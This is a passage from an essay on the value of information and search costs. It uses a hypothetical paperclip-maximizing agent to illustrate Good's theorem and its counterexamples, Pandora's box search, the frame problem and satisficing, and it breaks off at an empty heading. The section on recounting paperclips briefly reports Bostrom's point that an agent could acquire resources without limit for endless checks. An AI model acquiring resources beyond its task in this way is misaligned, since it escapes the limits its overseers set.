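In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. They would enjoy the novel more, but if they first read a summary that names the villain, they would prefer the biography, so they reasonably refuse the summary. Bradley and Steele answer that such information isn't free, because knowing the villain changes what reading the novel is like. That seems right, and it makes the case more a problem for careless uses of the theorem than for the theorem itself. A paperclip maximizer doesn't value suspense, so it has little reason to avoid information that would spoil it.

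The paperclip maximizer does have reason to worry about other agents. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) analyses a seller who gives away some information in order to charge more for the rest. In this model, free information can't benefit both seller and buyer, and the buyer's direct expected loss is at least as large as the seller's expected gain in revenue. The buyer would do better to refuse the free information but may be unable to. In one example, the seller can give it directly to a judge whose decision matters to the buyer. Similarly, a supplier could set its prices based on what it knew the paperclip maximizer had learned. Looking would then change the terms on which the maximizer acts, and the proof would no longer apply.

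Predictions cause a less familiar problem. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist correctly predicts which of two boxes an agent would take if it had no evidence about where the dollar is, and puts the dollar in that box. Someone who saw her do it offers the agent a note that is 90 per cent likely to name the right box. The agent will get the dollar if it doesn't read the note, but if it does, it will follow the note and can expect only 90 cents on average.

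The proof undervalues choosing without the note. The agent's choice is evidence about where the dollar is, so the agent can be sure that whichever box it takes will hold the dollar. The proof values either box at only 50 cents because, before the choice, each has an even chance of holding the dollar.

For some decision theories, this kind of trouble is general. In Gallow's example, a paperclip maximizer gave up 90 clips to avoid learning a prediction, because it chose whatever it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. Philosophers call this approach evidential decision theory, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails for it. Pettigrew reports Michael Nielsen's proof that, within a broad class of theories, free information always has value only under a particular kind of causal decision theory. Causal theories judge an act by what it would bring about. However, adopting one doesn't help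 with every predictor, because Schwarz's two-box case assumes a causal theory.

A defender of the theorem can fairly say that these agents are in unusual situations. Most facts about wire don't depend on what anyone predicted the agent would do.

### A clock with no marks on it

The agent must learn exactly one of several exclusive results, and Pettigrew gives a simple case where this condition fails and asking a question makes the agent worse off. A handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will answer "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. The agent can accept a gamble that wins 3 units if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before asking, the agent should decline, because accepting has an expected loss of a third of a unit. After either answer, if the agent takes the words at face value, it gives teal an even chance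 and accepts.

If the agent knows how the owner chooses answers, the problem is easy to fix. The agent should reason from the fact that it got a particular answer, as well as from what the answer means. After "teal or ochre", it then concludes that the handkerchief is ochre and declines the gamble. After "rose or teal", it still accepts. Asking is now worth a third of a unit.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case where this cure may not be available. A clock has one hand and no marks. The hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and an observer can't tell neighbouring directions apart at a glance. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns only that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. Two bets are on offer for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the number is odd, and the other if it is even. Before looking, the observer thinks each bet is worth 50 cents, so should buy neither.

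Suppose the observer looks, and the hand is at 53. The remaining possibilities are 52, 53 and 54, and two of these are even. The even bet now seems to be worth 67 cents, so the observer buys it and loses. If the hand is at 52, the possibilities are 51, 52 and 53, so the observer buys the odd bet and also loses. Wherever the hand is, looking leads to a loss of 60 cents. The observer can work this out beforehand and should refuse to look, even though looking is free and everything it would learn is true.

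Ahmed and Salow hold that the observer can't work out where the hand is because it doesn't know exactly what its evidence is. If it knew that its evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54", it could infer that the hand was at 53, since only then would it have that evidence. Had the hand been at 54, its evidence would have been "53, 54 or 55", and the observer can't tell the two situations apart from the inside.

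One objection Ahmed and Salow consider is that people can always tell what their evidence is. They reply that this is far from obvious, and that a supposed platitude about looking before you leap shouldn't depend on it. Another objection is that evidence can't guide someone who doesn't know what it is. They answer that a dog that smells no quarry on two of three paths and runs down the third is acting sensibly, even if it knows nothing about its own beliefs.

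The more damaging objection is that a glance may leave the observer more confident in the middle of the range than in its ends. If the observer gave 80 per cent to the true position and 10 per cent to each neighbour, it would buy the winning bet and benefit from looking. Ahmed and Salow accept this, but show that the problem returns, at a suitable price for the bets, whenever each neighbour gets more than 25 per cent.

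The clock example seems less of a problem for mechanical agents than for people. If a camera stores the reading "52 to 54", an agent that could read that record exactly would infer that the hand was at 53. The problem remains only if the agent reads its own records as imprecisely as it sees the clock.

Ahmed and Salow replace the theorem with the weaker principle that a rational agent will make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. The agent needn't learn the answer. For example, it could program a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of, and never find out what the material was. The principle is hard to deny, because the agent can still choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is, so it loses none of its original options. The principle also suggests that the agent's real interest is in having its actions fit the facts, and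 that knowledge is the usual way to achieve this but not the only one.

### Other attitudes to uncertainty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among its main challenges. Either can lead an agent to refuse free information.

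In Bradley and Steele's example of imprecise probabilities, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 units if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1 unit.

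If the agent first learns which urn the coin toss selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, since that urn might hold only white marbles or only black ones. The bet's expected value then ranges from a loss of 1 to a gain of 3. An agent that always judges a bet by its worst expected value will turn this one down and get nothing. If it foresees this, it would pay up to 1 unit not to learn which urn it is.

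Bradley and Steele think that no sensible person would pay to avoid evidence they could ignore. They prefer a more permissive rule, the maximality rule that Mogensen applies to altruists, but they don't conclude that imprecise probabilities are irrational. They prove that an agent using this rule is never required to pay to avoid such evidence, though it may be permitted to.

The best-known example of aversion to risk comes from the economist Maurice Allais. You hold one of 100 lottery tickets and must choose between two options. The first pays £1 million whatever your number is. The second pays £1 million on tickets 1 to 89, nothing on ticket 90 and £5 million on tickets 91 to 100. Many people take the certain million. But if both options are changed to pay nothing on tickets 1 to 89, many of the same people switch to the chance of £5 million.

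Suppose they could first learn whether their ticket was one of the first 89. If it is, both options pay the same, so the choice doesn't matter. If it isn't, both problems become a choice between a certain million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. Taking the million at that point would go against their present preference in the second problem, and taking the gamble would go against their present preference in the first. So in one of the two problems, they have a reason to avoid finding out.

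Buchak holds in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that people with such attitudes can be rational. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that, on Buchak's theory, an outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better, so an agent can give extra weight to doing badly. In Ahmed and Salow's comparison, such an agent is like a government that cares about equality across the whole country. The best tax schemes for each state may together produce a national distribution that the government dislikes.

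Defenders of Good's theorem often count the refusal of free evidence against any theory that allows it. They can add that a bookmaker could charge people who refuse free evidence for withholding it. Ahmed and Salow set out several replies without endorsing them. One is that no such bookmakers exist. Another is that the appeal of free evidence isn't a neutral starting point, because learning a little can also move one's beliefs further from the truth, and the two sides disagree about whether that risk is always worth taking. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) go further in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, arguing that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable from the standpoint of forming good beliefs.

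None of this affects an agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips. But wanting only paperclips doesn't determine an agent's attitude to risk, and one that is especially averse to a bad year might turn down information that a less cautious one would accept.

### An agent that doubts its own reasoning

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth presents a problem even for agents that maximize expected utility with precise probabilities and fixed utilities. The proof requires the agent to be certain that it will respond correctly to what it learns, and Neth thinks hardly any agent should be certain of this. People misjudge evidence in well-documented ways, and he notes that any physical agent, including an artificial one, might malfunction.

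In his example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. A moderate bet wins or loses $1, a reckless one wins $2 or loses $10, and she can also decline to bet. If she sees the first toss, she should give the same side a two-thirds chance of coming up again, which would make a moderate bet on it worth a third of a dollar on average. But she suspects that she might get carried away and become 90 per cent confident. She would then make the reckless bet, which she now estimates would lose $2 on average. If she thinks the chance of this is above one in seven, she should choose not to see the first toss.

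Neth accepts that it would be irrational for Ann to overreact to the information, but it isn't irrational for her to think that she might. The same reasoning explains why teachers mark essays without looking at the names, and why some investors don't check their shares every day.

The paperclip maximizer can make a similar calculation. Suppose it fears that it will run process B whatever the test shows, which would average 60 clips instead of 128. If the chance of that is above about 41 per cent, it should refuse the test and run process A. But it may be able to do better by wiring the test to the machinery so that a positive result starts B and a negative one starts A. It would then gain the full 28 clips on average without having to trust its later judgement.

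## Searching when each inspection has a cost

Good's theorem applies only when gathering information uses no resources, but a paperclip maximizer will usually have to use some. Suppose it has several designs for a new machine. To find out how many extra clips a design would yield, it has to build a prototype, and every prototype uses steel that could have become clips. The factory floor has room for only one machine, so it will keep only the best.

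In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), Weitzman solved a general version of this problem. Pandora faces a set of closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown size. She knows the odds of each possible prize in every box, and she learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. She pays a fee for each box she opens, can stop at any time, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

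She could in principle work backwards from the cases where only one box is still closed. But 20 boxes can be open or closed in more than a million combinations, and the right choice in each also depends on the best prize so far. Weitzman showed that she needs only one number for each box.

### The reservation value

That number is the box's reservation value, the sure payoff at which an agent is indifferent between taking the payoff and paying to open the box. Suppose the box pays v with probability p and otherwise nothing, the fee is c, and the agent already has a prize z that it can keep. Opening the box helps only if it pays, and the agent then gains v − z. It is indifferent when the expected gain equals the fee:

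p(v − z) = c, so z = v − c/p

If a box has many possible prizes, z is the value at which the average amount by which the prize exceeds z equals the fee. A prize below z counts as zero in this average.

Weitzman also interprets the reservation value as the average profit an agent would make if it had an endless supply of identical boxes and opened them until one paid out. The agent would open 1/p boxes on average and spend c/p on fees, leaving v − c/p.

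The rule for searching has two parts. The agent should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and it should stop once its best prize is above the reservation value of every closed box. Here are three boxes that each cost 10 clips to open:

| Box | Prize | Chance of the prize | Average gain from opening only this box | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 300 | 0.1 | 20 | 200 |
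| A | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 0.9 | 26 | about 29 |

The agent opens B first and stops if it finds 300 clips. Otherwise it opens A, and stops if it finds 100. It opens C only if both are empty. It averages 67.7 clips after fees, compared with 61.2 if it opens all three boxes. Both policies end with the same prize every time, because A never holds more than 300 clips and C never holds more than 100. The difference comes from the fees, since the agent that follows the rule opens 2.35 boxes on average instead of three.

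Starting with B makes sense even though it has the lowest average gain of the three, because finding the 300 clips there saves both of the other fees. If the agent started with A and found 100 clips, it would still be worth opening B for the chance of 300, so finding the 100 wouldn't save B's fee. Starting with A yields 66.7 clips on average, even if the agent makes the best choices from then on.

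A more short-sighted agent might always open whichever box offers the largest expected improvement on its best prize so far, ignoring what it could do afterwards. With these boxes it would average 66.2 clips, so it would lose little. However, Scully and Terenin (2025) note in *The Gittins Index* that the loss can be arbitrarily large in other cases. The Gittins index, which John Gittins developed for choosing among several uncertain processes, is a more general form of the reservation value.

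In Weitzman's research example, a company can develop two technologies, alpha and omega. Alpha will save it 100 or 55, with equal chances, and omega will save it 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop, has a higher average payoff and a better worst case, and varies less. The company should still develop omega first, because the expected value is then 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. Weitzman concluded that options with a small chance of a very large payoff should be "prime candidates for early investigation".

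The agent should still leave some boxes closed, even if every other box is empty. Suppose it also has a box D, which costs 10 clips to open and pays 100 with probability 0.05. Opening D would lose the agent 5 clips on average even if it had nothing else, so D's reservation value is negative and the agent should leave it closed. D holds more than any of the other three boxes about one time in 44, but an agent that follows the rule will never find out when it does.

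### Why no cleverer plan does better

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that is easier to follow than Weitzman's. One way to explain the idea is to imagine a backer who pays all the agent's inspection fees. In return, if the agent keeps a prize worth more than its box's reservation value, the backer takes the excess.

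By the definition of the reservation value, the average excess in a box equals its fee. On average, the backer therefore breaks even on a box if the agent always keeps a prize that exceeds the reservation value, and loses money if the agent sometimes passes up such a prize. The backer can never expect a profit, so the agent can't expect to do better alone than with the backer's help.

With the backer's help, looking is free, but each prize is capped at its box's reservation value. At best, the agent gets the largest capped prize. For the three boxes, that is 200 clips with probability 0.1, 80 with probability 0.45 and about 29 with probability 0.405, for an average of 67.7. So no plan for these boxes can average more than that.

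Weitzman's rule reaches this limit. The agent opens the boxes in descending order of reservation value, so a prize that exceeds its own box's reservation value also exceeds those of all the boxes still closed. The agent therefore stops and keeps the prize, and the backer breaks even.

### Boxes that can do damage

The exhaustive search argument covers knowledge that could harm the agent, and Weitzman's model can include some such harm. In a footnote, he allows for a chance that opening a box causes an accident that ends the search and destroys every prize found so far.

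Suppose box B has a 5 per cent chance of causing such an accident. Its reservation value falls from 200 to about 128, because any prize the agent already holds is now at risk. The agent should still open B first. If the chance of an accident were above about 12 per cent, the agent should open A first and leave B closed if A contains a prize. The agent in this model counts danger as part of the cost of inspection, and it needs an estimate of the danger before it opens a box. The model doesn't cover a box that changes what the agent wants, because the prizes would then have no fixed value.

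### One prize among a thousand boxes

Sometimes an agent should be willing to open every box. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 boxes holds a prize, the fee is 1 clip per box, and the boxes look identical from outside. The prize is equally likely to be in the first box the agent opens, the second, or any other, so finding it takes 500.5 openings on average. The agent should therefore search until it finds the prize if the prize is worth more than 500.5 clips.

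Weitzman's formula would give the wrong answer here. If the prize is 600 clips, the first box has a one in 1,000 chance of holding it, so opening that box alone loses 0.4 clips on average. Its reservation value would be negative, and the formula would rule out opening it. Yet searching until the prize is found gains 99.5 clips on average. The formula assumes that the boxes are independent, but here each empty box makes the others more likely to hold the prize, so an agent that has opened 600 empty boxes has more reason to continue than it had at the start.

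The exhaustive search argument works in this kind of situation. The agent has no clues and must be prepared to open every box, but it knows that the prize is there and what it is worth. If there were only an even chance that one of the boxes held a prize, the agent would open all 1,000 boxes for nothing half the time, and the prize would have to be worth more than 1,500.5 clips to justify the search.

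Clues can greatly reduce the number of openings needed. Suppose the boxes are in a numbered row, and each empty box contains a note marked "higher" or "lower" to show the direction of the prize. The agent opens a box in the middle, discards the half that can't hold the prize, and repeats the process with the rest. Ten openings are always enough, because they can cover up to 1,023 boxes. The agent is therefore certain to find the prize after examining at most 1 per cent of the boxes.

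Even an imperfect clue can save a lot of work. If the boxes are on ten shelves of 100, and a label names the right shelf nine times out of ten, the agent can start with that shelf and go on to the others if necessary. It will then open 100.5 boxes on average. Screening in advance this way keeps the guarantee, because it decides the order of the search without permanently ruling out any box.

A clue can also be worth paying for. A catalogue that identified the right box would reduce the average fees from 500.5 clips to 1, so an agent that was going to search anyway should pay up to 499.5 clips for it. A library may resemble this case more than a row of unmarked boxes, because it has a catalogue and many of its books have bibliographies. The agent may well do better starting with a book that contains no useful trick but lists the books that do.

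### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

A defender of exhaustive search could reply that the agent has no justification for trusting its clues, citing Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Wolpert and Macready proved that if one search method does better than another on some class of problems, it does correspondingly worse on the rest. Averaged over every possible problem, all methods, including blind search, perform equally well.

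The theorems concern a searcher that examines options one at a time and never examines the same one twice. A "problem" assigns a value to every option. Suppose each of 1,000 boxes holds between 1 and 100 clips, and every assignment of numbers to boxes is equally likely. If the agent finds 97 clips in one box, it has learned nothing about any other box, so no order of opening them is better than any other.

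The agent may still do better to leave some boxes unopened. If the fee is 2 clips per box, every box has a reservation value of 80.5, so the agent should stop as soon as it finds at least 81 clips. One box in five holds that much, so on average the agent will open about five boxes and have 80.5 clips left after fees. If it opened all 1,000, it would pay 2,000 clips for a prize of at most 100. The theorems compare ways of choosing what to examine next, but they don't determine how long it is worth continuing.

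In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert, one of the theorems' discoverers, warns against reading them as a claim that all problems are equally likely. He uses that assumption as a tool for comparing methods. In practice, a method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it will meet. A searcher that halves the row of boxes at every step does well because the notes are true. If every note pointed the wrong way, it would do worse than an agent that opened boxes at random.

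*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, when the options range over the real numbers, the equal-performance result holds only in a few extreme cases with little practical importance. According to *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, we can't expect the conditions necessary for the result to hold in general. For example, a paperclip maximizer experimenting with furnace temperatures has good reason to expect 901 degrees to give much the same steel as 900.

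But as Wolpert notes, the agent needs grounds for thinking that its method suits the world's structure, not just that the world has some structure. He imagines two scientists who test the same set of prediction methods on past data. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the one that did worst. Without some assumption about the world, there is no reason to expect the first scientist to predict better than the second. Similarly, without such an assumption, an agent that judges a shelf by the last ten books it read there has no more reason to choose shelves that have been useful so far than shelves that have been useless.

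Part of whowhowho's argument still holds, since an agent can't prove from logic alone that its way of screening knowledge is any good. But the same is true of everything else it does, including making paperclips, because it can't prove from logic alone that the next piece of wire will bend like the last one. If it trusts its experience when making paperclips, it has no special reason to distrust that experience when screening knowledge.

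### The agent that recounts its paperclips

Once Bostrom's agent has made its 32 paperclips, all it has left to do is check that it has succeeded. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something is wrong with the batch, and that each check, together with any repairs, halves this chance. If success is worth 1, the first check is worth 0.005, the second 0.0025, and so on. If every check also reduces the agent's payoff by one millionth, the thirteenth is still worth making, since it adds about 1.2 millionths. The fourteenth would add only 0.6 millionths, so the agent stops after 13.

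Reducing the cost of each check has little effect on how many the agent makes. At a trillionth per check, it would stop after 33, only 20 more than before. But if checks cost nothing, it would never stop, and Bostrom adds that it could acquire resources for them without limit.

A modest goal doesn't by itself limit how much an agent inquires, and in this example it leads to more inquiry. When a paperclip maximizer recounts its clips, it uses electricity that could make more of them, so even a tiny improvement from the recount has to be weighed against the clips it could have made. The agent with 32 clips has no other use for that electricity, so recounting doesn't set back its goal.

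The assumption that each check halves the agent's doubt would fail if all the checks shared a flaw. A camera that misreads the shape of a clip will misread it every time, so after a while another photograph will hardly reduce the doubt. The agent would then do better to build a different camera or study how cameras go wrong. This could extend its inquiry well beyond the 32 clips on the table. It may even study a subject as remote as the history of hymn tunes, if it thinks there is any chance of finding a reason there to doubt its count.

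### Looser rules

Weitzman listed many features of real searches that his model leaves out, and warned that small changes could make his rule fail. For instance, if Pandora may open only one of the three boxes above, she should open A, even though it doesn't have the highest reservation value. Later researchers have found some of the other changes easier to handle than he expected.

An agent can also look in stages, such as by reading a summary before the book or making a drawing before building a prototype. Beyhaghi and Cai report that a form of Weitzman's rule is still optimal if the agent has to complete every stage before it can claim the prize. Suppose a drawing of box B's design costs 2 clips and exposes half of the designs that would fail, and a prototype then costs 8. B's reservation value rises from 200 to 236 because the agent often avoids paying for the prototype. A cheap first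 look can make it reasonable to start inquiries that would be too expensive to carry out in full every time.

Some books make sense only to someone who has read an earlier one. Beyhaghi and Cai report that if each box has at most one box that the agent must open before it, one can still calculate reservation values that give the best order. Suppose an elementary textbook contains nothing useful itself, but the agent must read it to understand an advanced book that has a 50% chance of containing a trick worth 500 clips. If each book takes 10 clips to read, the textbook has a reservation value of 460. The agent can calculate this value before opening the textbook if it knows what the textbook will prepare it to read.

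The agent may also not know the odds. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that reservation prices still determine the best search when the agent learns the odds while searching, for a large class of learning rules. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-$N$ for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) considers repeated draws from one unknown distribution. Its algorithm calculates the highest reservation price that is plausible given the draws so far, and stops once the best prize found exceeds it. This makes the agent cautious about stopping at first, when it knows little, and less cautious later.

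Other researchers let the agent face the same boxes over many rounds, with fresh prizes each time, and see only the contents of the boxes it opens. They measure its regret, which is its total shortfall against an agent that knew the odds from the start. In *Improved Regret and Contextual Linear Extension for Pandora's Box and Prophet Inequality*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2025) reduced the known bound on regret for n boxes and T rounds from about n√T to about √(nT). With 100 boxes and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound falls from 100,000 to 10,000, or from 0.1 to 0.01 per round.

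*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Hu and Ghuge, 2026) gives a similar bound for a wider class of problems. The method uses optimistic estimates, which rate a seldom-opened box higher than the data alone would suggest, so the agent keeps trying the box until it has enough evidence against it. The estimate for a rarely opened box may remain poor, but this does little harm if the best policy would rarely open that box.

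Hu and Ghuge also show that their rate is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, even for an agent that sees inside every box in every round. The agent loses more in the early rounds because it starts out knowing little, but seeing everything would not greatly slow the growth of its worst-case losses as the number of boxes and rounds increases.

*Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies a harder variant in which the agent can take a box without opening it. This saves the inspection fee, but the prize may be worse than expected. With the three boxes above, an agent that finds B and A empty should take C unopened. It will get 36 clips on average, instead of the 26 it would get if it opened C first. This option raises the agent's expected total from 67.7 to 72.2.

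The agent shouldn't skip inspection too early, though. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) points out that an unopened box is worth the same as a sure prize equal to its average contents. The agent should therefore never take a box unopened while another closed box has a reservation value above the first box's average. C's average is 36, so the agent should try B and A first.

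This variant is hard because the best way to treat one box can depend on what the agent found in the others. Scully and Terenin explain that if the alternatives are poor enough, the agent should take the box unopened, since it would almost certainly keep the contents anyway. If the alternatives are better, it should open the box before deciding, and if they are better still, it should ignore the box. One number per box is no longer enough to determine the best plan, and finding that plan is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is both exact and fast for large numbers of boxes.

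Approximate plans can still do well. Beyhaghi and Cai report that an agent can always get at least 80 per cent of the best possible expected payoff with a plan that settles in advance which boxes it would inspect before taking them. They also describe methods that get arbitrarily close to the best payoff, but these need more computation the closer they get. A paperclip maximizer would therefore use time and electricity to work out which boxes to open, as well as to open them.

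## A robot that must decide what to ignore

Working out which boxes to open takes time, and an agent may have to act before it has finished. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out will also bring the bomb.

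The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans before it acts. It proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off as it is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. So the designers teach a third robot, R2D1, to tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones and ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications. It adds each irrelevant implication it finds to a list of those it must ignore, and the bomb goes off before it acts.

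The story is a problem for the main reply so far to the exhaustive search argument, which is that an agent can estimate what a piece of knowledge is worth before having it. R2D1 screens in advance, but it does so by examining every implication in turn. A paperclip maximizer that estimated the value of every book in an enormous library, one at a time, would just be replacing one exhaustive search with another. The robots don't even need new information, since everything that matters follows from what they already believe.

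### Relevance

Dennett calls this the frame problem, a term John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had coined for a narrower difficulty. A program that reasons by logic can't assume that painting a cup leaves it where it is, or that moving it leaves its colour unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that with M actions and N properties, the programmer may have to write almost M × N statements about what actions don't change. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 statements. Researchers have more or less solved the narrow problem with logics in which an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does.

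The wider problem is how the robot can tell where to look for such evidence. Many programs update only the facts that an action is supposed to change. If a robot running such a program takes a cup out of a cupboard, it will update the position of the cup but not of a spoon inside the cup, the same mistake R1 made with the bomb.

Which facts are relevant to the robot depends on its task. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now clear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress in this, because a program that recognises its situation by the relevant features needs some broader situation to determine which features those are. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the whole frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how anything that isn't magic responds to relevance in context.

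More accurate beliefs wouldn't solve the robot's problem. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 0.7864 chance that the wheels will make an audible noise and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find the probability about the bomb among all the others before the bomb goes off. The decision theory in the earlier cases starts once the agent has the right possibilities in mind. According to Dennett, a robot needs to work with a small part of what it knows, "well-chosen, but not chosen by exhaustive consideration".

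People constantly ignore knowledge they don't need. We know that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, but we don't check this before making a sandwich. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) describe someone who decides to cook osso bucco for their grandmother because she likes Italian food. This person doesn't go through everything they know about her tastes, and may forget that she once complained about the veal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had held that rational belief takes account of all the relevant evidence available. Sperber and Wilson answer that nobody does this, and ask why rationality would require us to use everything relevant in our memories but not everything relevant in libraries.

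Sperber and Wilson propose that the mind weighs the effect of a line of thought against the effort it takes. It starts with whatever comes to mind most easily, puts more effort into lines of thought that are changing its beliefs, and drops those that no longer are. It doesn't have to calculate effect or effort, as long as it responds when they increase or decrease. This works because evolution and experience have made useful things easier to notice and remember. Seeing a snake, for example, brings to mind what one knows about snakes. Sperber and Wilson accept that the mind will give up too early on some ideas with great hidden potential.

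Fodor objected to such proposals, arguing that human limitations may explain why there is a boundary around what we consider, but not how we draw it. This is a fair complaint about our understanding of the mind, but it doesn't support exhaustive search, because a robot with even a crude boundary will save its battery at least some of the time, which R2D1 never does.

### Deciding how long to decide

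Suppose the robot decides to limit its thinking. Deciding how long to think also takes thought, and the robot could ask how long to spend on that decision. Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), writes P for the original problem and F(P) for the problem that also includes the effort of solving P. Solving F(P) takes effort too, so there is a further problem F(F(P)), and so on without end. Leonard Savage, who proved a version of Good's theorem, suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as something to decide about would lead to an endless regress.

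In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) gives an example in which someone must choose between $100 and a prize of $200 that they get only if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime. In one sense the chooser knows everything relevant, because the number is written down in front of them. They could test it by hand, buy a program or read a book about algorithms, but they don't know how well any of these would work, so they may want to investigate them first.

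In practice, a little knowledge can make most of this unnecessary. If the last digit is even, the number isn't prime. Even without looking at the number, the chooser could reason that only about one in 1,150 numbers of this length is prime. If someone picked the number at random, the second option is worth about $199.83 on average, and a primality test could add less than ten cents. But the test might be worth running if a trickster picked the number.

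Reasoning about what to think about doesn't generally make the problem easier. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that an agent that subtracts a penalty for thinking from the value of each plan still has to find the plan with the highest resulting value, which is typically harder than the original problem. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three such tasks are computationally hard: dividing thinking time among several problems, dividing it among several possible actions, and choosing a few observations to identify the agent's situation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) concludes that an agent can't ignore this extra work, so it must also decide how to divide its time between planning and thinking about how to plan.

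Lipman shows that the regress can end in one sense. He starts with the available actions and adds every way of resolving uncertainty about them, then every way of resolving uncertainty about those, and so on. Eventually, perhaps after infinitely many steps, this produces a set of options that already contains every way of improving the choice among them. The agent then takes whichever option looks best to it. But this is a way for a theorist to build a consistent model, and Lipman stresses that the agent doesn't think through the sequence. Economists can use his result to rebut a charge of incoherence, but R2D1 couldn't use it to retrieve its battery.

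*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) distinguishes this regress about when to stop from another, which it calls the problem of turning stones. To decide what is relevant, an agent may have to look at things that turn out to be irrelevant. The paper proposes that the agent end the first regress by accepting a less than optimal choice at the highest level, and never start the second, so that most irrelevant things don't enter the analysis. The agent also misses some relevant things, because it acts as soon as it finds an adequate argument for doing so.

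Conlisk advises economists to stop at F(P), the problem of how much effort to spend on a decision P. He considers that a sensible question, but asking how much effort to spend on answering it seems to him overly convoluted. He admits that stopping at F(P) is a compromise, since someone who can't solve P may be no better at solving F(P).

Another reason not to climb very far is that the possible gain is limited. Suppose a paperclip maximizer would make 100 clips on average by acting at once, and 140 if it could think without limit and without using any time or resources. If a simple stopping rule already gets it 135, after subtracting the clips lost to thinking, then a better rule, a better way of choosing rules and all the levels above can add at most 5 clips in total. The agent can only estimate these numbers, but even a rough estimate can show that there is little left to gain.

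### Good enough

A satisficing agent ends the regress by stopping its search at the first option that is good enough. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), describes a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller doesn't need to know how likely a better offer is or estimate the cost of waiting for one.

Simon estimated that looking eight moves ahead for each player in chess gives about 10²⁴ possible lines of play. A player can instead look for a move that seems to lead to a clear win and check only the opponent's replies to it. If one reply spoils the plan, the player tries another move. In two positions that Simon examined, this reduced the number of lines to fewer than 100. If every win is equally good, a player who has found a guaranteed win can't improve on it by considering other lines.

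A fixed threshold could leave the agent searching forever, so Simon lets the threshold change. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wants a machine that makes 100 clips an hour, and lowers its threshold by 5 each time it rejects a design. The first four designs would make 70, 90, 60 and 85 clips an hour. If the agent can't go back to a design it has rejected, it will accept the fourth, because by then its threshold has fallen to 85. If it can go back, it will accept the second as soon as its threshold falls to 90.

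This takes very little calculation, but the agent never finds out whether the fifth design would have made 500 clips an hour. Its standard also depends on where it started and how quickly it adjusts. Weitzman's reservation value is also a threshold, but it comes from the odds and the fees, which a satisficing agent may not know.

In *"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes*, Attouch and Soubeyran (2009) model an agent whose standard for accepting an option depends on what it already has. At each step, the agent explores options near its present one and switches only if the improvement is large enough and the benefits of switching exceed some fraction of the costs. Under suitable conditions, it settles into a routine that it prefers to any change. The routine may be worse than nearby options that the agent thinks aren't worth the effort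 of reaching.

An agent can want as many paperclips as possible and still satisfice when it searches, because a longer search might lose it more clips than it gains. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes two common responses to the regress. One is to weaken the standards of rationality, and the other is to judge an agent's actions by how rationally it deliberated. On the second view, the agent that missed the fifth design may have done nothing wrong.

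### What one more thought is worth

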